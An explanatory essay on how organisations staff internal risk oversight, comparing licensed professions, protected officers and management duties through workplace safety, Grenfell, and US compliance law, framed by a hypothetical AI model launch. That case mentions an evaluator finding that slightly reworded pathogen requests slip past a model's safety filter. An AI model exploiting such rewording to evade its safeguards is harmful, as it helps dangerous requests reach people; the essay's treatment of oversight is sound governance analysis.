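# Specialist profession or managers' duty: two models for overseeing AI risk inside organisations

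## What a profession and a general management duty each mean for oversight

Work that can badly hurt people is done in chemical plants, in banks and at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Overseeing such a risk from inside the organisation means finding the danger, judging how bad it is and getting somebody to act in time. Lawmakers and companies have mainly staffed that work through either a specialist profession or a generalist duty. A specialist profession, such as company auditing, has its own body of knowledge, entry test, code of conduct and disciplinary process, and is run by an organisation outside the employer. Under a generalist duty, ordinary managers answer for a risk as part of running their piece of the business, as a factory manager answers for both output and injuries. The protected officer falls between the two. This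 is an employee, such as a data protection officer in the European Union, whose post, tasks and protection from dismissal come from a statute but who needs no licence.

Workplace safety, corporate compliance, banking, data protection and accountancy have had decades to settle on some mixture of a specialist profession and a general management duty, while frontier AI developers have had a few years.

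### One launch decision under three arrangements

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a model in two weeks. An evaluator, whose job is to test the model's safeguards, finds that slightly rewording requests for help with dangerous pathogens gets them past the filter that should block them. Under the company's safety framework, its published policy on how it identifies, limits and makes decisions about severe risks from its models, the model must pass this test before release. The head of product thinks the gap is narrow, expects a patch within a month and wants to ship on time.

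Under a generalist duty, the head of product decides whether to launch. That person is responsible for both the launch date and the risk, and is accountable if somebody later uses the model to do harm. The evaluator can advise, and can go to the chief executive or the board if company rules provide for it. But the evaluator objects as an ordinary employee, protected only by general employment and whistleblowing law. People who want the launch control the evaluator's bonus, next project and job.

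If the evaluator belongs to a licensed profession and the law forbids release without a licensed evaluator's signature, the evaluator can veto a release. The company can look for a more obliging evaluator, but the replacement would be bound by the same professional code. An evaluator who refuses to sign may lose their job, but one who signs when the model has failed may be struck off the professional body's register, and no other employer could then use them for the work. Most of this depends on the signature rule. Without it, the evaluator would still have a code of conduct, but the head of product could release the model anyway.

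If the evaluator is a protected officer, a statute lists their tasks, such as monitoring and advising, gives them access to the company's top management, and bars the company from dismissing them for doing those tasks. Management still makes the decision unless the statute also gives the officer the power to stop the work. The officer can still be undermined in ways that are slower and harder to prove than dismissal, such as a budget that never grows or test results that arrive after the launch meeting. An officer who passes a model without proper scrutiny can't be struck off, because there is no professional register.

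These arrangements differ in how much authority and independence they give an overseer. Authority is the power to respond to a problem by advising, escalating to the board or stopping the work. Independence is the freedom to reach and report a judgement without losing pay, position or career prospects. A person can have one without the other. The protected officer has a fair amount of independence but little authority, and the head of product has the reverse.

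### The three lines model

Large organisations usually mix these arrangements, and they commonly describe the mix using the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors set out the current version in *The IIA's Three Lines Model* (2020) and updated it in September 2024. The first line is the managers who deliver the product and are responsible for its risks. The second is specialists who support, monitor and challenge those managers, for instance on legal compliance or information security. The third is internal audit, which reports to the board on whether the controls work.

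In the launch case, the head of product is in the first line and the evaluator in the second. Internal auditors would check whether the release gate works in general, how often anyone has overridden it, and whether the board heard about it, but they would not rule on the model itself. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, include release gates and override controls among the things auditors could review at a frontier developer. They judge that governance audits cost less than audits of the models themselves and produce findings that stay valid for longer.

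The Institute of Internal Auditors says second-line roles are "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines and accountabilities", because advice and challenge are part of how management makes decisions. A chief risk officer may report directly to the board, as some financial regulators require, but first-line managers are still responsible for managing the risk. The three lines model is therefore essentially a general management duty supported by specialists, and the institute leaves open whether those specialists need a licence.

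Internal audit has real independence because the board hires and fires its head. To keep that independence, auditors take no management decisions and do not vouch for work they recently ran themselves. They are therefore better placed than anyone else in the organisation to speak freely about the launch, but they have no power to stop it.

### Certificates, titles and reserved work

People who call for "a profession" of risk overseers can mean any of three things, and the legal effects differ a great deal.

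The weakest form is a voluntary certificate, which a private body awards to people who pass its tests but which nobody needs to do the work. Such a body can still become powerful by persuading employers, insurers and clients to prefer its members. Lester (2025), in *Professional (self-)regulation and qualified status in the UK*, calls this private ordering and cites surveying and some branches of engineering as occupations that have done it very well. Other bodies have remained voluntary associations with limited influence.

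A protected title restricts who can use a name, but the work behind it can remain open to anyone. In the UK, the Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC) keeps the register for physiotherapists, paramedics and several other health occupations, and its *Misuse of title* explains that using one of their designated titles with intent to deceive is a criminal offence. British law also protects the word "architect" but, as Lester points out, reserves none of the functions people associate with architects.

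A reserved activity, the strongest of the three, is work that the law allows only qualified and registered people to do. British examples include auditing companies, servicing gas appliances and shoeing horses. The law may reserve the work without protecting the job title. Anybody in Britain can call themselves an accountant or an auditor, for example, but only a qualified person can sign off a company's statutory accounts. In *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), the National Governors Association warns that many "certified" occupations in the United States are really licensed, because practitioners need the certificate to provide the service.

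In the launch case, a certificate would only improve the evaluator's CV. A protected title would stop the company from calling an unqualified person a "registered AI evaluator", but the company could still have that person sign off as a "launch readiness lead". The evaluator's refusal would have legal force only if sign-off were a reserved activity and a rule required it before release.

It is hard to define the limits of a reserved activity when the work blends into ordinary technical work. NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur (2023) report in *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* that every Canadian province and territory reserves the title "software engineer", but each controls the work in its own way. They add that the national engineering body has found software engineering troublesome to regulate because it overlaps with software development. Testing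 AI models is similarly hard to separate from ordinary technical work.

Britain does not restrict most oversight jobs in large companies to members of a regulated profession. The Department for Business and Trade's *UK regulated professions and their regulators*, updated in May 2025, lists statutory auditors, radiation protection advisers and dangerous goods safety advisers, but not compliance officers, data protection officers or general workplace safety officers.

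### How occupations win control of their work

In *Theory and the Professions*, the sociologist Eliot Freidson (1989) defined a profession as an occupation whose members control recruitment, training and the work itself, and whose work calls for discretionary judgement grounded in formal, abstract knowledge. The alternatives are control by customers through the market and control by a central authority such as the state or a firm's management. His *Professionalism, the Third Logic* treated professional control as a rival to both. A specialist corps of risk overseers would need this autonomy, so that other evaluators, rather than a product manager, would judge whether an evaluator had tested a model properly.

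An occupation cannot seize that control by itself. Freidson argues that it has only knowledge to bargain with, so it must persuade those with power, above all the state, to grant it a near-monopoly, which it does by promising competence, ethics and self-discipline. Freidson also says that professions' performance rarely, if ever, matches their claims.

Magali Sarfatti Larson was more suspicious. Her *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977) described professions as a collective project to shelter members from competition and turn scarce expertise into monopoly income and status. Some economic evidence is consistent with her view. The Upjohn Institute's *Occupational Regulation & Licensing* summarises research by Morris Kleiner, who found that licensing does little to improve the overall quality of services but raises the pay of licence holders. That should worry anyone who wants to license AI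 evaluators, but licensing may affect the quality of risk oversight differently, since oversight mainly benefits outsiders who never buy the service.

Andrew Abbott shifted attention from single professions to the competition between them. Abbott (1986), in *Jurisdictional Conflicts*, studied complaints about unqualified legal practice in England from 1870 to 1940 and in two American states from 1910 to 1950, and concluded that competition for work is the determining fact in the history of professions. American lawyers competed mainly with corporations, and English lawyers with the state. Abbott's 1988 book made the ability to take over new areas of work part of the definition of a profession. The 2019 review *The system of professions* quotes the key line that "only professions expand their cognitive domain by using abstract knowledge". On this view, a new group of AI overseers would have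 to compete with security engineers, lawyers, auditors and machine-learning researchers, who can all claim to know whether a model is fit to release. It is an open question whether AI evaluation yet has a body of abstract knowledge that the others lack.

*Professional Occupations and Organizations*, by Muzio, Aulakh and Kirkpatrick, contrasts a functionalist view, in which a profession's monopoly and self-regulation serve the public, with a power view, in which they serve its members. A lawmaker does not have to choose between these views, because a licence can provide some public protection and some private advantage at once. The practical task is to find out how much of each it provides.

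### The professional with one client

Most classic accounts of professional independence picture a practitioner who has many clients and does not depend on any one of them. Freidson saw that when clients are few, sophisticated and powerful, they "call many of the shots". A study of the Chicago bar by John Heinz and Edward Laumann had found that prestigious lawyers serving large corporations had less power over their clients than neighbourhood lawyers serving individuals. An overseer on the payroll is the extreme case, because the only client is also the employer.

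In the Akzo Nobel case of 2010, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that legal professional privilege does not cover a company's exchanges with its in-house lawyers. It reasoned that in-house lawyers are less independent of their employer than outside lawyers are of a client, even when they are bar members bound by professional ethics rules.

Survey evidence is milder, but contested. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, surveyed more than 1,200 in-house lawyers. Most felt comfortable telling their employer that it could not take an unethical action, according to the SRA's *In-house solicitors' independence valued, but minority struggle* (2023). Legal Futures' *Minority of in-house lawyers face ethical challenges, SRA finds* reports that 10% said their regulatory obligations had been compromised, often because of heavy workloads.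 The SRA's *In-house solicitors thematic review* adds that 5%, or around 60 people, had come under pressure to suppress information that conflicted with those obligations. Thirty general counsel then signed a letter, which the Law Gazette covered, objecting that such pressure is common.

Neither source is ideal. Lawyers answering their own regulator have a reason to play down trouble, and people who sign letters are seldom typical. A low average is also weak evidence about the launch case, where one signature holds up a major product, because most in-house advice concerns routine matters.

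In occupational health, the legal standing of salaried experts makes some difference. Walters (2024), in *Professions, power and paradox in occupational safety and health*, borrows the phrase "salarial subordination" to describe experts' dependence on an employer's wage. Company doctors are also dependent in this way, but they keep a professional autonomy that the law often backs. Safety generalists, who have grown in number since the 1970s, have no comparable backing. Walters suspects capture, in which overseers come to serve the interests of those they oversee. This remains a suspicion because Walters also finds very little research on the generalists' daily work.

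NiFhaolain and colleagues, who propose a statutory profession for AI, suggest one remedy. They want professional obligations to override duties to the employer, and they want the law to treat dismissal for meeting those obligations as wrongful. This would help an evaluator who is openly sacked, but it would do less for one whose contract the company lets run out.

### The best argument for each model

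The usual case for specialists rightly starts with their skill, since a head of product may not understand why a safeguard failed or whether a patch is likely to hold. A company can hire skilled people without a profession, but a profession adds a shared standard and a loyalty outside the firm. If evaluators everywhere apply the same test, a company gains little by looking for a more lenient one. An evaluator who loses their job for refusing to sign off keeps their licence and the respect of colleagues who might employ them next.

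Managers hold the means of fixing the problem. The evaluator can find the hole in the filter, but closing it takes engineers, computing time and perhaps a month's delay, all of which the head of product controls. Earlier choices about training data and testing time also did much to produce the failure, long before any specialist saw the model. A separate safety department also risks letting everyone else stop thinking about safety. In the worst case, it becomes symbolic compliance, meaning posts, policies and paperwork that show concern for a risk without changing what the organisation does.

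Each argument shows the other model's weak point. A specialist without a budget can only object. A manager with a launch target has a strong incentive to find the evaluator's result unconvincing, so a general management duty works only if neglecting it has consequences for the manager as serious as those of missing the target.

### Five questions, and a warning about the evidence

The same questions apply to each field in which lawmakers and companies have had to choose:

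1. Who may do the job? The answer may be anyone, anyone with a certificate, or only people on a register.
2. Who appoints and pays the overseer?
3. What can the overseer stop, as distinct from advise on or escalate?
4. What happens to the overseer who objects, and to the one who fails to?
5. What outcomes has anyone measured, such as injuries, frauds or data breaches, as opposed to posts filled and policies written?

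The literature is thinnest on the fifth. Freidson complained in 1989 that researchers knew a reasonable amount about professional associations and schools, but far less about how professionals do their work. Even where figures exist, comparing firms that employ overseers with firms that do not is likely to mislead, because careful firms hire more overseers.

Comparing firms that employ specialists with firms that don't can be badly misleading if careful firms are more likely to employ them. Suppose there are 100 careful firms, which average two serious incidents a decade, and 100 careless firms, which average six, and that specialists make no difference to either. If 80 of the careful firms and 20 of the careless ones employ a specialist, the firms with specialists average 2.8 incidents a decade and the firms without average 5.2. A researcher who could not see which firms were careful might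 wrongly conclude that specialists cut incidents by almost half.

The bias can also make overseers look worse than they are. Some firms hire an overseer because they have just had a disaster, so overseers become associated with dangerous firms. A competent overseer also finds and records incidents that would otherwise go unnoticed, so the number of recorded incidents can rise while the workplace gets safer. Comparing the same firm before and after the hire does not fully solve the problem, because a firm that hires after an unusually bad year would probably have had a better next year even without an overseer.

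More convincing evidence comes from changes that firms did not choose. If a law requires every company above a certain size to appoint an officer, researchers can compare companies just above the threshold with those just below it, or follow both groups from before the law to after. Even then, the result applies to the post as that law designed it, with its particular powers and protections, and may not carry over to an overseer for whom the answer to the third or fourth question is different.

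## Workplace safety officers

West Germany's 1973 workplace safety act required employers to appoint qualified safety specialists. Britain's 1974 act placed the duty to keep workplaces safe on employers and managers, without requiring them to hire a safety officer.

### Two laws from the 1970s

The British act came out of a committee under Lord Robens, which reported in 1972. After a century of piecemeal rules about particular machines and trades, the committee wanted safety to rest with "those who create the risks and those who work with them" (quoted in Walters). The Health and Safety at Work Act therefore gives employers a generalist duty to protect their workers so far as is reasonably practicable. If an employer breaks the law through a manager's consent, connivance or neglect, prosecutors can charge the manager too.

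The specialist came later, with a 1989 European directive that required employers to use competent advice on safety. Britain implemented it through regulations in 1992 and reissued them in 1999. An employer must now appoint at least one "competent person" to help, someone with enough training and experience, or knowledge and other qualities, for the task. The regulations specify no qualification and set up no register, but they give preference to a competent employee over an outside consultant. Since 1993, employees with designated safety duties have also been able to bring a claim if their employer dismisses or mistreats them for carrying out those duties. British safety officers are therefore partly protected, but they can claim only after the dismissal or mistreatment, and the protection does not guarantee them access to the board.

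The German act, which is far more detailed, requires employers to appoint company doctors and safety specialists in writing. The specialists must be engineers, technicians or master craftsmen with additional training in safety. They report directly to the head of the site. Nobody may instruct them on how to apply their expertise or penalise them for doing their job. If the site head rejects a proposal, the specialist can take it to the employer or the board, which must explain any refusal in writing and send a copy to the works council, which employees elect to represent them. The works council must also agree before the company appoints or removes a specialist on its own staff.

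The German specialist is a protected officer who must also be qualified, but who cannot stop the work. The employer still makes the decisions and is responsible for the result. Much of the protection depends on the works council, so it is weaker in companies without one. Attempts to spread this kind of independence by treaty have had limited success. The International Labour Organization's 1985 convention on occupational health services requires that their staff be professionally independent of both employers and workers, but by Walters's count only 35 countries have ratified it.

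### What chartered membership gives

Britain's main professional body for this work is the Institution of Occupational Safety and Health (IOSH). It developed from a section for industrial safety officers that the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents set up in 1945, and it had membership examinations by 1960. Chartered members must show qualifications and experience, keep their knowledge up to date and follow a code of conduct, and IOSH can expel them for breaking it. In return they get letters after their name and a title that employers recognise.

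No work is reserved for IOSH members. An employer can appoint a competent person who has never belonged to IOSH, and an expelled member can keep advising companies. The charter is a voluntary but widespread certificate. *Superior safety performance* (Cameron, Hare and Duff, 2007) surveyed 101 British construction contractors and found that 81 used safety staff who were IOSH members.

Voluntary certification has done less well in Australia. The Safety and Health Innovation Network's *Role of Occupational Health and Safety (OHS) Professionals* (2026), a literature review published by RMIT University, reports that few members of the Australian institute have taken up its certificates, because neither regulators nor employers ask for them. People there can rise from safety coordinator to general manager whatever their education. In the podcast episode *Is OHS management a profession?*, Rae and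 Provan say this leaves a professional body to choose between keeping the unqualified out and growing by admitting anyone who pays, and they think either choice makes its recognition mean less.

### Why companies came to want safety generalists

Until the 1970s, large industrial firms relied mostly on doctors, nurses, occupational hygienists and safety engineers, each with their own professional association. Only afterwards did the most numerous safety professionals become generalists, who know something about every workplace hazard and a good deal about running a safety system. Walters gives several reasons for this change. New laws covered sectors that had previously had little safety regulation, and employers there needed affordable help. Many governments also stopped funding the older occupational health services and left them to the market. Above all, companies began managing safety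 through formal systems of audits, procedures, training records and rules about workers' behaviour, and they needed people to run them.

A safety generalist's contract often covers both advising on safety and making the company's safety system work, which makes independence harder. An adviser who finds that the system is failing may be reporting on their own performance. Internal auditors avoid this problem by refusing to vouch for work they recently managed, but few safety generalists can do the same.

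Walters also argues that the Robens reforms assumed employers and organised workers would decide together how to control risks and use expert help. Unions then lost much of their strength, and the salaried expert who was meant to serve that joint process ended up working for the employer. If this is right, a duty on managers needs somebody outside management with enough power to enforce it. However, Walters relies on history and research on other salaried professions, and has no direct measure of whether safety advice got worse.

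As early as 1987, a doctoral thesis at Aston University, *Role function and responsibilities of the safety practitioner*, found that British safety practitioners' roles and performance varied largely because of how much control employers and managers had over them. In early 2026, Ayres, May and colleagues surveyed 335 engineering professionals in 22 countries, including 19 who worked in health, safety and environment, for *Gatekeepers Under Pressure*. Twelve of the 19 said they often met resistance when they raised concerns, and six often felt pressure to accept more risk than they thought right. Only two often felt pressure to sign off before the safety conditions were met.

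Eleven of those 19 had no degree, compared with 4 of the 81 commissioning engineers, who test systems before handover. Ayres and colleagues suspect that safety staff have less influence in disputes because the people they have to overrule have more formal qualifications. If they are right, that is a reason to professionalise the role, but a sample of 19 is too small to settle the question.

### Accident rates and safety staff

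Borys (2014), in *The Value Proposition for the Occupational Health and Safety Professional*, searched for evidence on whether firms with safety specialists have fewer accidents and retrieved 58 articles. Only two, both from construction, received the top grade for strength of evidence. Another 22 were graded moderate, and the remaining 34 were weak evidence or expert opinion. Borys devised the grading scale for this review and acknowledged that the studies fell well short of the standards of a conventional ranking of evidence. The two top-graded studies reported correlations, whereas in medicine the top grade usually goes to randomised trials.

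The International Network of Safety and Health Practitioner Organisations, a federation of professional bodies, commissioned the review as part of its work to raise the profession's standing, and the Canadian Society of Safety Engineering sponsored it. IOSH paid for the survey by Cameron and colleagues, one of the two top-graded studies. These organisations had an obvious interest in the answer, but that doesn't make the results wrong, and Borys includes studies that found no benefit.

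Cameron and colleagues compared contractors by their reportable accidents in one year per 100,000 site workers. They found that accident rates were about 60% lower with in-house safety staff than with outside consultants alone, and about 60% lower where safety staff could give orders. Of their results, these two are the most useful to anyone arguing for strong specialists.

| Contractors | Number of firms | Mean accident rate |
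|---|---|---|
| In-house safety staff only | 68 | 1,274 |
| Outside consultants only | 13 | 3,168 |
| In-house only, turnover under £25 million | 21 | 2,127 |
| Consultants only, turnover under £25 million | 10 | 3,591 |
| Safety staff can give orders | 28 | 745 |
| Safety staff only advise | 73 | 1,909 |
| Line managers with the highest level of safety training | 5 | 211 |
| Line managers with up to two days' safety training | 34 | 1,825 |

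Firm size accounts for a good part of the in-house result. Ten of the 13 firms that relied on consultants had a turnover below £25 million, and small contractors in the sample had about four times the accident rate of those above £100 million. If every firm had had the average accident rate for its turnover band, the in-house group would have averaged about 1,435 and the consultant group about 2,173, so size alone would have made the in-house rate about a third lower. Among the small firms, those with in-house staff still had a rate 41% lower, but with so few firms the difference could easily have been chance. In-house staff may well help, but this survey can't show by how much.

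The selection problem also affects the result for authority. Every safety officer who could give orders also held a senior post, and a firm that puts a safety officer in senior management probably takes safety seriously in other ways. Contractors that rewarded good safety performance, or whose clients asked about accident rates, also had much lower rates. Cameron and colleagues say they had too few firms to separate these influences. About 70% of their sample had accident rates below the industry average, so the survey provides little evidence about the worst firms, where an overseer with real authority might matter most.

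Firms that trained their line managers had the lowest rate in the table, at 211. There were only five such firms, so the figure deserves little weight, but it supports giving the duty to trained managers at least as strongly as anything in the survey supports using specialists.

Cameron and colleagues also worked out how much a contractor should spend on safety staff. They fitted one curve to the cost of the staff and another to the cost of accidents, and the total was lowest when staff cost 0.1% of turnover. At that level of spending, their curves give an accident rate of 3,600, about twice the industry average of 1,790, so they sensibly recommend treating 0.1% as a minimum. Their model counts what accidents cost the firm, but much of the harm falls on injured workers, so a company that staffed oversight only to save money would probably spend too little on it.

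Rebbitt's 2012 study, the other one that Borys graded as strong, compared the number of safety professionals with death rates in American, British and Canadian construction. Death rates were lower where certified professionals were more plentiful, but the number of less qualified safety practitioners made no difference. This is the most direct evidence in the review that the qualification itself matters. But places with more certified professionals may also have stricter regulators or richer contractors, and comparing whole industries can't rule that out.

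Better-designed studies gave more mixed results. In the 1970s the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health compared 42 pairs of companies matched by industry, size and region but with very different accident records. Safety training that included lectures by the company's specialist was among the features of the safer companies. When researchers then visited seven of the pairs, they no longer found the specialist's role among the features that mattered. A later study of 62 American hospitals found that having a safety professional made no difference to injury rates. Borys also found no evidence on whether safety professionals reduce occupational disease, which develops slowly and is easier for a company to overlook.

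The newest outcome study, *Who should manage worker safety to reduce occupational accidents?* (Wiengarten, Durach and colleagues, 2025), used European workplace surveys from 2014 and 2019. Establishments where the owner managed safety had more accidents, even after allowing for size. Results were best under an employee representative in small establishments and under a dedicated safety officer in larger ones. Owners' stronger interest in profit may explain their worse results, but the surveys don't show what would have happened in the same establishments under someone else. The finding counts against leaving safety to owners, but less against making salaried managers responsible for it.

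### What safety staff spend their time on

An accident rate can't show what a safety officer did to change it. For *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (2019), Provan, Rae and Dekker interviewed 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals every month for six months, and an embedded researcher watched them at work for more than 240 hours. The researchers sorted the professionals' tasks into four kinds. Physical safety work changes the workplace, for example by fitting a guard to a machine. Administrative work maintains the company's rules and systems, demonstrated work shows regulators or clients that the company is safe, and social work keeps up the shared belief that safety matters.

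The 12 professionals spent their time on administrative, demonstrated and social work. Provan and colleagues found no work aimed at reducing risks to workers, and the professionals often could not say what a task was meant to achieve. When their advice conflicted with line managers' objectives, the objectives came first. Two of the same researchers had already distinguished the activities a company carries out in the name of safety from the prevention of injury, in *Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019). A company can carry out many such activities while doing little to prevent injury, which is very close to symbolic compliance.

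A more charitable reading is possible. If line managers are responsible for physical safety, as the Robens model intends, one would expect them to fit the guards while the specialists look after the system. Paperwork can also prevent injuries, as when a permit stops someone from entering a tank full of gas. But the managers also overrode the advice they got, which makes this reading hard to accept in full. Still, this was a close study of only 12 people, and Sidney Dekker, a co-author, had been criticising safety bureaucracy in print for years.

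The RMIT review shows that these complaints are common. In the older surveys it cites from Quebec and Australia, managers sought safety staff's advice on technical points but seldom on strategic ones, such as which machinery to buy, and safety staff spent more time on protective equipment and procedures than on the design of work. In a French survey, 44% of safety professionals said their company excluded them from management committee meetings, and only 2.5% felt at ease negotiating with management. Danish law requires construction projects to have safety coordinators, but they too were seldom involved in planning and design, so a legal requirement to have a specialist evidently does not ensure that the specialist takes part in important decisions.

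Safety staff mostly have to rely on persuasion. In one Australian study, managers and safety professionals agreed that citing rules and regulations was one of the less effective ways to persuade and that a reasoned case worked better, but the professionals still cited rules. Safety professionals in another Australian study thought that relying on legal obligations damaged relationships they would need later, but they also felt a moral duty to take a firm stand when work became unsafe. Someone overseeing AI risk who must keep managers' goodwill will have to choose which objections to press.

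Specialists can also weaken managers' sense of duty just by being there. In a 1995 paper that Borys's review discusses, Andrew Hale warned that a safety professional who takes on coordination because the manager is short of time may let the manager regard safety as someone else's job. The international network that commissioned the review deliberately avoided the title "safety manager" in its framework of roles, in case companies took it to mean that line managers could hand over their responsibility.

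### Who the safety expert answers to

Accident rates in construction mostly reflect frequent injuries such as falls. Refinery explosions are so rare that a company can go decades without one while the danger grows. Nobody can therefore judge the company's oversight by counting explosions. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has instead studied the organisation charts of companies that had disasters, and concludes that technical experts should report to a central function rather than to the managers whose plants they oversee.

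In *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo set out the argument. Local managers at BP ran semi-independent businesses, and before the Texas City refinery explosion of 2005 they decided how to handle major hazards with little oversight from corporate experts. Engineers Ireland's *Texas City refinery explosion* notes that BP did centralise financial performance. Before the Gulf of Mexico blowout in 2010, an engineer who proposed a safer practice had to persuade a local manager who also had production and cost targets to meet. The manager could reject the proposal without a more senior engineer considering it.

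NASA had a similar problem. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven, the accident board recommended an independent technical authority with no responsibility for schedules or costs. The authority would be responsible for the technical requirements, and only it could waive them. It would also verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. Under such an authority, the head of product in the AI launch case would lose the power to release a model that had failed a required test. The board modelled its proposal on the American nuclear navy, which ran dangerous reactors with very few accidents.

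Hopkins and his colleagues discuss companies where a site safety manager answers to both the site's boss and a corporate safety leader. Usually one of the two chooses the safety manager, sets the goals and decides the bonus, and the safety manager pays attention to that person. The other can only offer advice that the safety manager is free to ignore. Hopkins and his colleagues would give that power to the corporate safety leader, while the safety manager continues to provide services to the site. Regulators have struggled with the same choice for bank risk officers.

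The objection is that experts who are further from the work know less about it. The RMIT review acknowledges that experts outside the operational chain can challenge managers more freely and are harder to ignore. But they may not be there when somebody makes a decision, and their advice can arrive as an afterthought. An expert who reports to the site manager sees more and hears about problems earlier, but may hesitate to raise anything that makes the manager look bad, and can end up protecting the manager instead of the workers. Monteiro and colleagues accept some of the case against centralising. Senior executives can become overloaded and slow to respond, which is one reason large companies decentralise.

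Disaster investigations are poor evidence of how often a structure fails, because they leave out the decentralised companies that had no disaster, and because investigators who know the outcome find it easy to see which objection should have won. Jimmie Hinze made one useful comparison in American construction in 2002. Projects whose safety professional reported to the site manager had a higher average accident rate than those whose safety professional reported to a senior safety manager or to head office. This result fits Hopkins's view, though the explanation may be that better-run companies are more likely to choose central reporting. The RMIT review concludes that very little evidence favours any one structure in construction.

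Some of the disagreement goes away once where experts work and whom they report to are treated as separate choices. A safety engineer can work at the refinery every day while somebody at head office appoints them, appraises them and sets their pay. That keeps most of the local knowledge and removes the most direct kind of pressure. The engineer still has the awkwardness of working beside people whose plans they may have to block, and the arrangement doesn't help if head office wants to cut costs as much as the site does.

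### Building safety after Grenfell

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. Judith Hackitt, a former chair of the Health and Safety Executive, reviewed the building rules for the government and recommended in 2018 that every high-rise residential block have a named building safety manager with suitable skills. The government's Building Safety Bill of 2021 required whoever was responsible for such a block to appoint one.

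Ministers dropped the post of building safety manager in 2022, before the bill became law, mainly because leaseholders would have paid the manager's salary through their charges. The Building Safety Act instead leaves the duty with the "accountable person", usually the building's owner or the body that has to repair it, who must assess and manage the risks of fire and structural collapse. Owners may still hire a building safety manager, but they can divide up the work however they like. Like the Robens model, the Act names a duty-holder and leaves staffing to them.

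By contrast, there has been pressure to regulate fire engineers, who design how a building will resist a fire and let people escape. Anybody in Britain can use the title. In its final report of September 2024, the Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommended that the law should protect the profession and that an independent body should set standards, keep a register and regulate members' conduct. It also wanted applications to build or refurbish a high-rise block to include a fire safety strategy by a registered fire engineer, which would make that work a reserved activity. The inquiry had seen what can happen without such checks, having found that the assessor who carried out the tower's fire risk assessments had misrepresented his experience and qualifications. In February 2025 the government said it would act on all the inquiry's recommendations.

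Differences between the two jobs help to explain why the legal requirement for building safety managers was dropped while fire engineers moved towards licensing. Every block would have needed a building safety manager on a permanent salary, doing work for which the owner was already responsible. A fire safety strategy is a single technical document produced at a fixed stage of a project, so a regulator can refuse an application without a registered engineer's name on it.

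## Corporate compliance and bank risk officers

A corporate compliance officer in the United States writes a company's rules for staying within the law, trains its staff and looks for breaches. The job does not require a licence. Securities firms and some other regulated businesses already employed such people before 1991, when the US Sentencing Commission, which writes sentencing rules for federal courts, introduced a formula that lowered the fine for any convicted company that had made a serious effort to prevent crime. The formula did much to establish the job, which then spread to ordinary companies.

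### A discount on the fine

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2024) sets out how a judge calculates a company's fine. The judge starts with a base fine, usually the largest of the company's gain, the victims' loss and a figure from a table. The judge then works out a culpability score, starting from five points. FindLaw's *Compliance Programs to Detect and Prevent Crime* lists four things that raise the score: taking part in or tolerating the crime, earlier violations, breaching an order and obstructing justice. Admitting the crime and cooperating lowers the score, as does an effective compliance programme, which takes off three points. The final score sets the lowest and highest multiples of the base fine.

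A company with a base fine of $10 million and a score of five faces a fine of between $10 million and $20 million. Taking off three points cuts the range to between $4 million and $8 million.

In 1991 the U.S. Sentencing Commission described a good compliance programme only in the commentary to its guidelines. Its *Effective Compliance and Ethics Programs in Chapter Eight* (2004) put stricter criteria into the guidelines themselves, partly in response to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The board must now understand and oversee the programme, and a senior manager must take overall responsibility for it. Whoever runs it from day to day must have adequate resources, appropriate authority and direct access to the board. Managers and a specialist therefore share the work, much as in the three lines model. But the company can appoint anyone it likes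 as the specialist and dismiss them under ordinary employment law, and it need not give them the power to block anything.

The commission also gives companies a financial incentive to have the head of compliance report directly to the board. A company can lose the discount if its senior managers took part in the crime, but since 2010 it has been able to keep it if the head of compliance has that reporting line and took no part in the offence, the compliance programme finds the crime before outsiders do, and the company promptly tells the authorities.

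Judges almost never grant the discount for an effective compliance programme. Of the 4,946 organisations sentenced between fiscal years 1992 and 2021, 11 had their score reduced for one (U.S. Sentencing Commission, *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, 2022). Almost 90% of offenders had no programme, and the commission suggests that lacking one may contribute to a prosecution. The high share could also be because programmes prevent crime, because prosecutors spare companies that have them, or because many of the companies that end up in court are too small to have one.

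### Boards and prosecutors

In 1996 a court ruling gave directors their own reason to want a compliance programme. Caremark, a health care company, had paid about $250 million to settle claims over illegal payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the payments. The Delaware Court of Chancery, whose rulings govern many large American companies, approved a modest settlement of the shareholders' suit. The judge, William Allen, cited the sentencing guidelines and said that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for alerting them to possible lawbreaking.

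Directors breach this duty only by a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, which shareholders find very hard to prove. A board that sets up a reporting system and pays attention to it is usually not liable, even if the system misses a crime, so the duty mainly punishes boards that have no such system. In 2019, for example, the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak, because the complaint plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety.

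For a large company, the sentencing discount usually matters less than whether prosecutors decline the case, settle it without a conviction or press charges. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), prosecutors weigh the compliance programme both as it was at the time of the offence and as it is when they decide on charges, so a company can still gain by improving its programme afterwards. They ask whether the programme is well designed, has enough resources and power, and works in practice. They also ask whether the company has ever stopped or changed a deal because compliance staff objected, which is a good test of those staff's authority.

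That version of the guidance dates from September 2024 and was still in use in 2026, according to Mondaq's *Despite Reduced Enforcement, Strong Compliance Programs Remain Essential*. DLA Piper's *DOJ announces its first Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the department also adopted its first common policy for all corporate crime except antitrust. Under it, companies that report their own misconduct, cooperate and fix their compliance failures may avoid prosecution or pay much smaller penalties. Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* therefore advises compliance leaders to review how they investigate and disclose misconduct.

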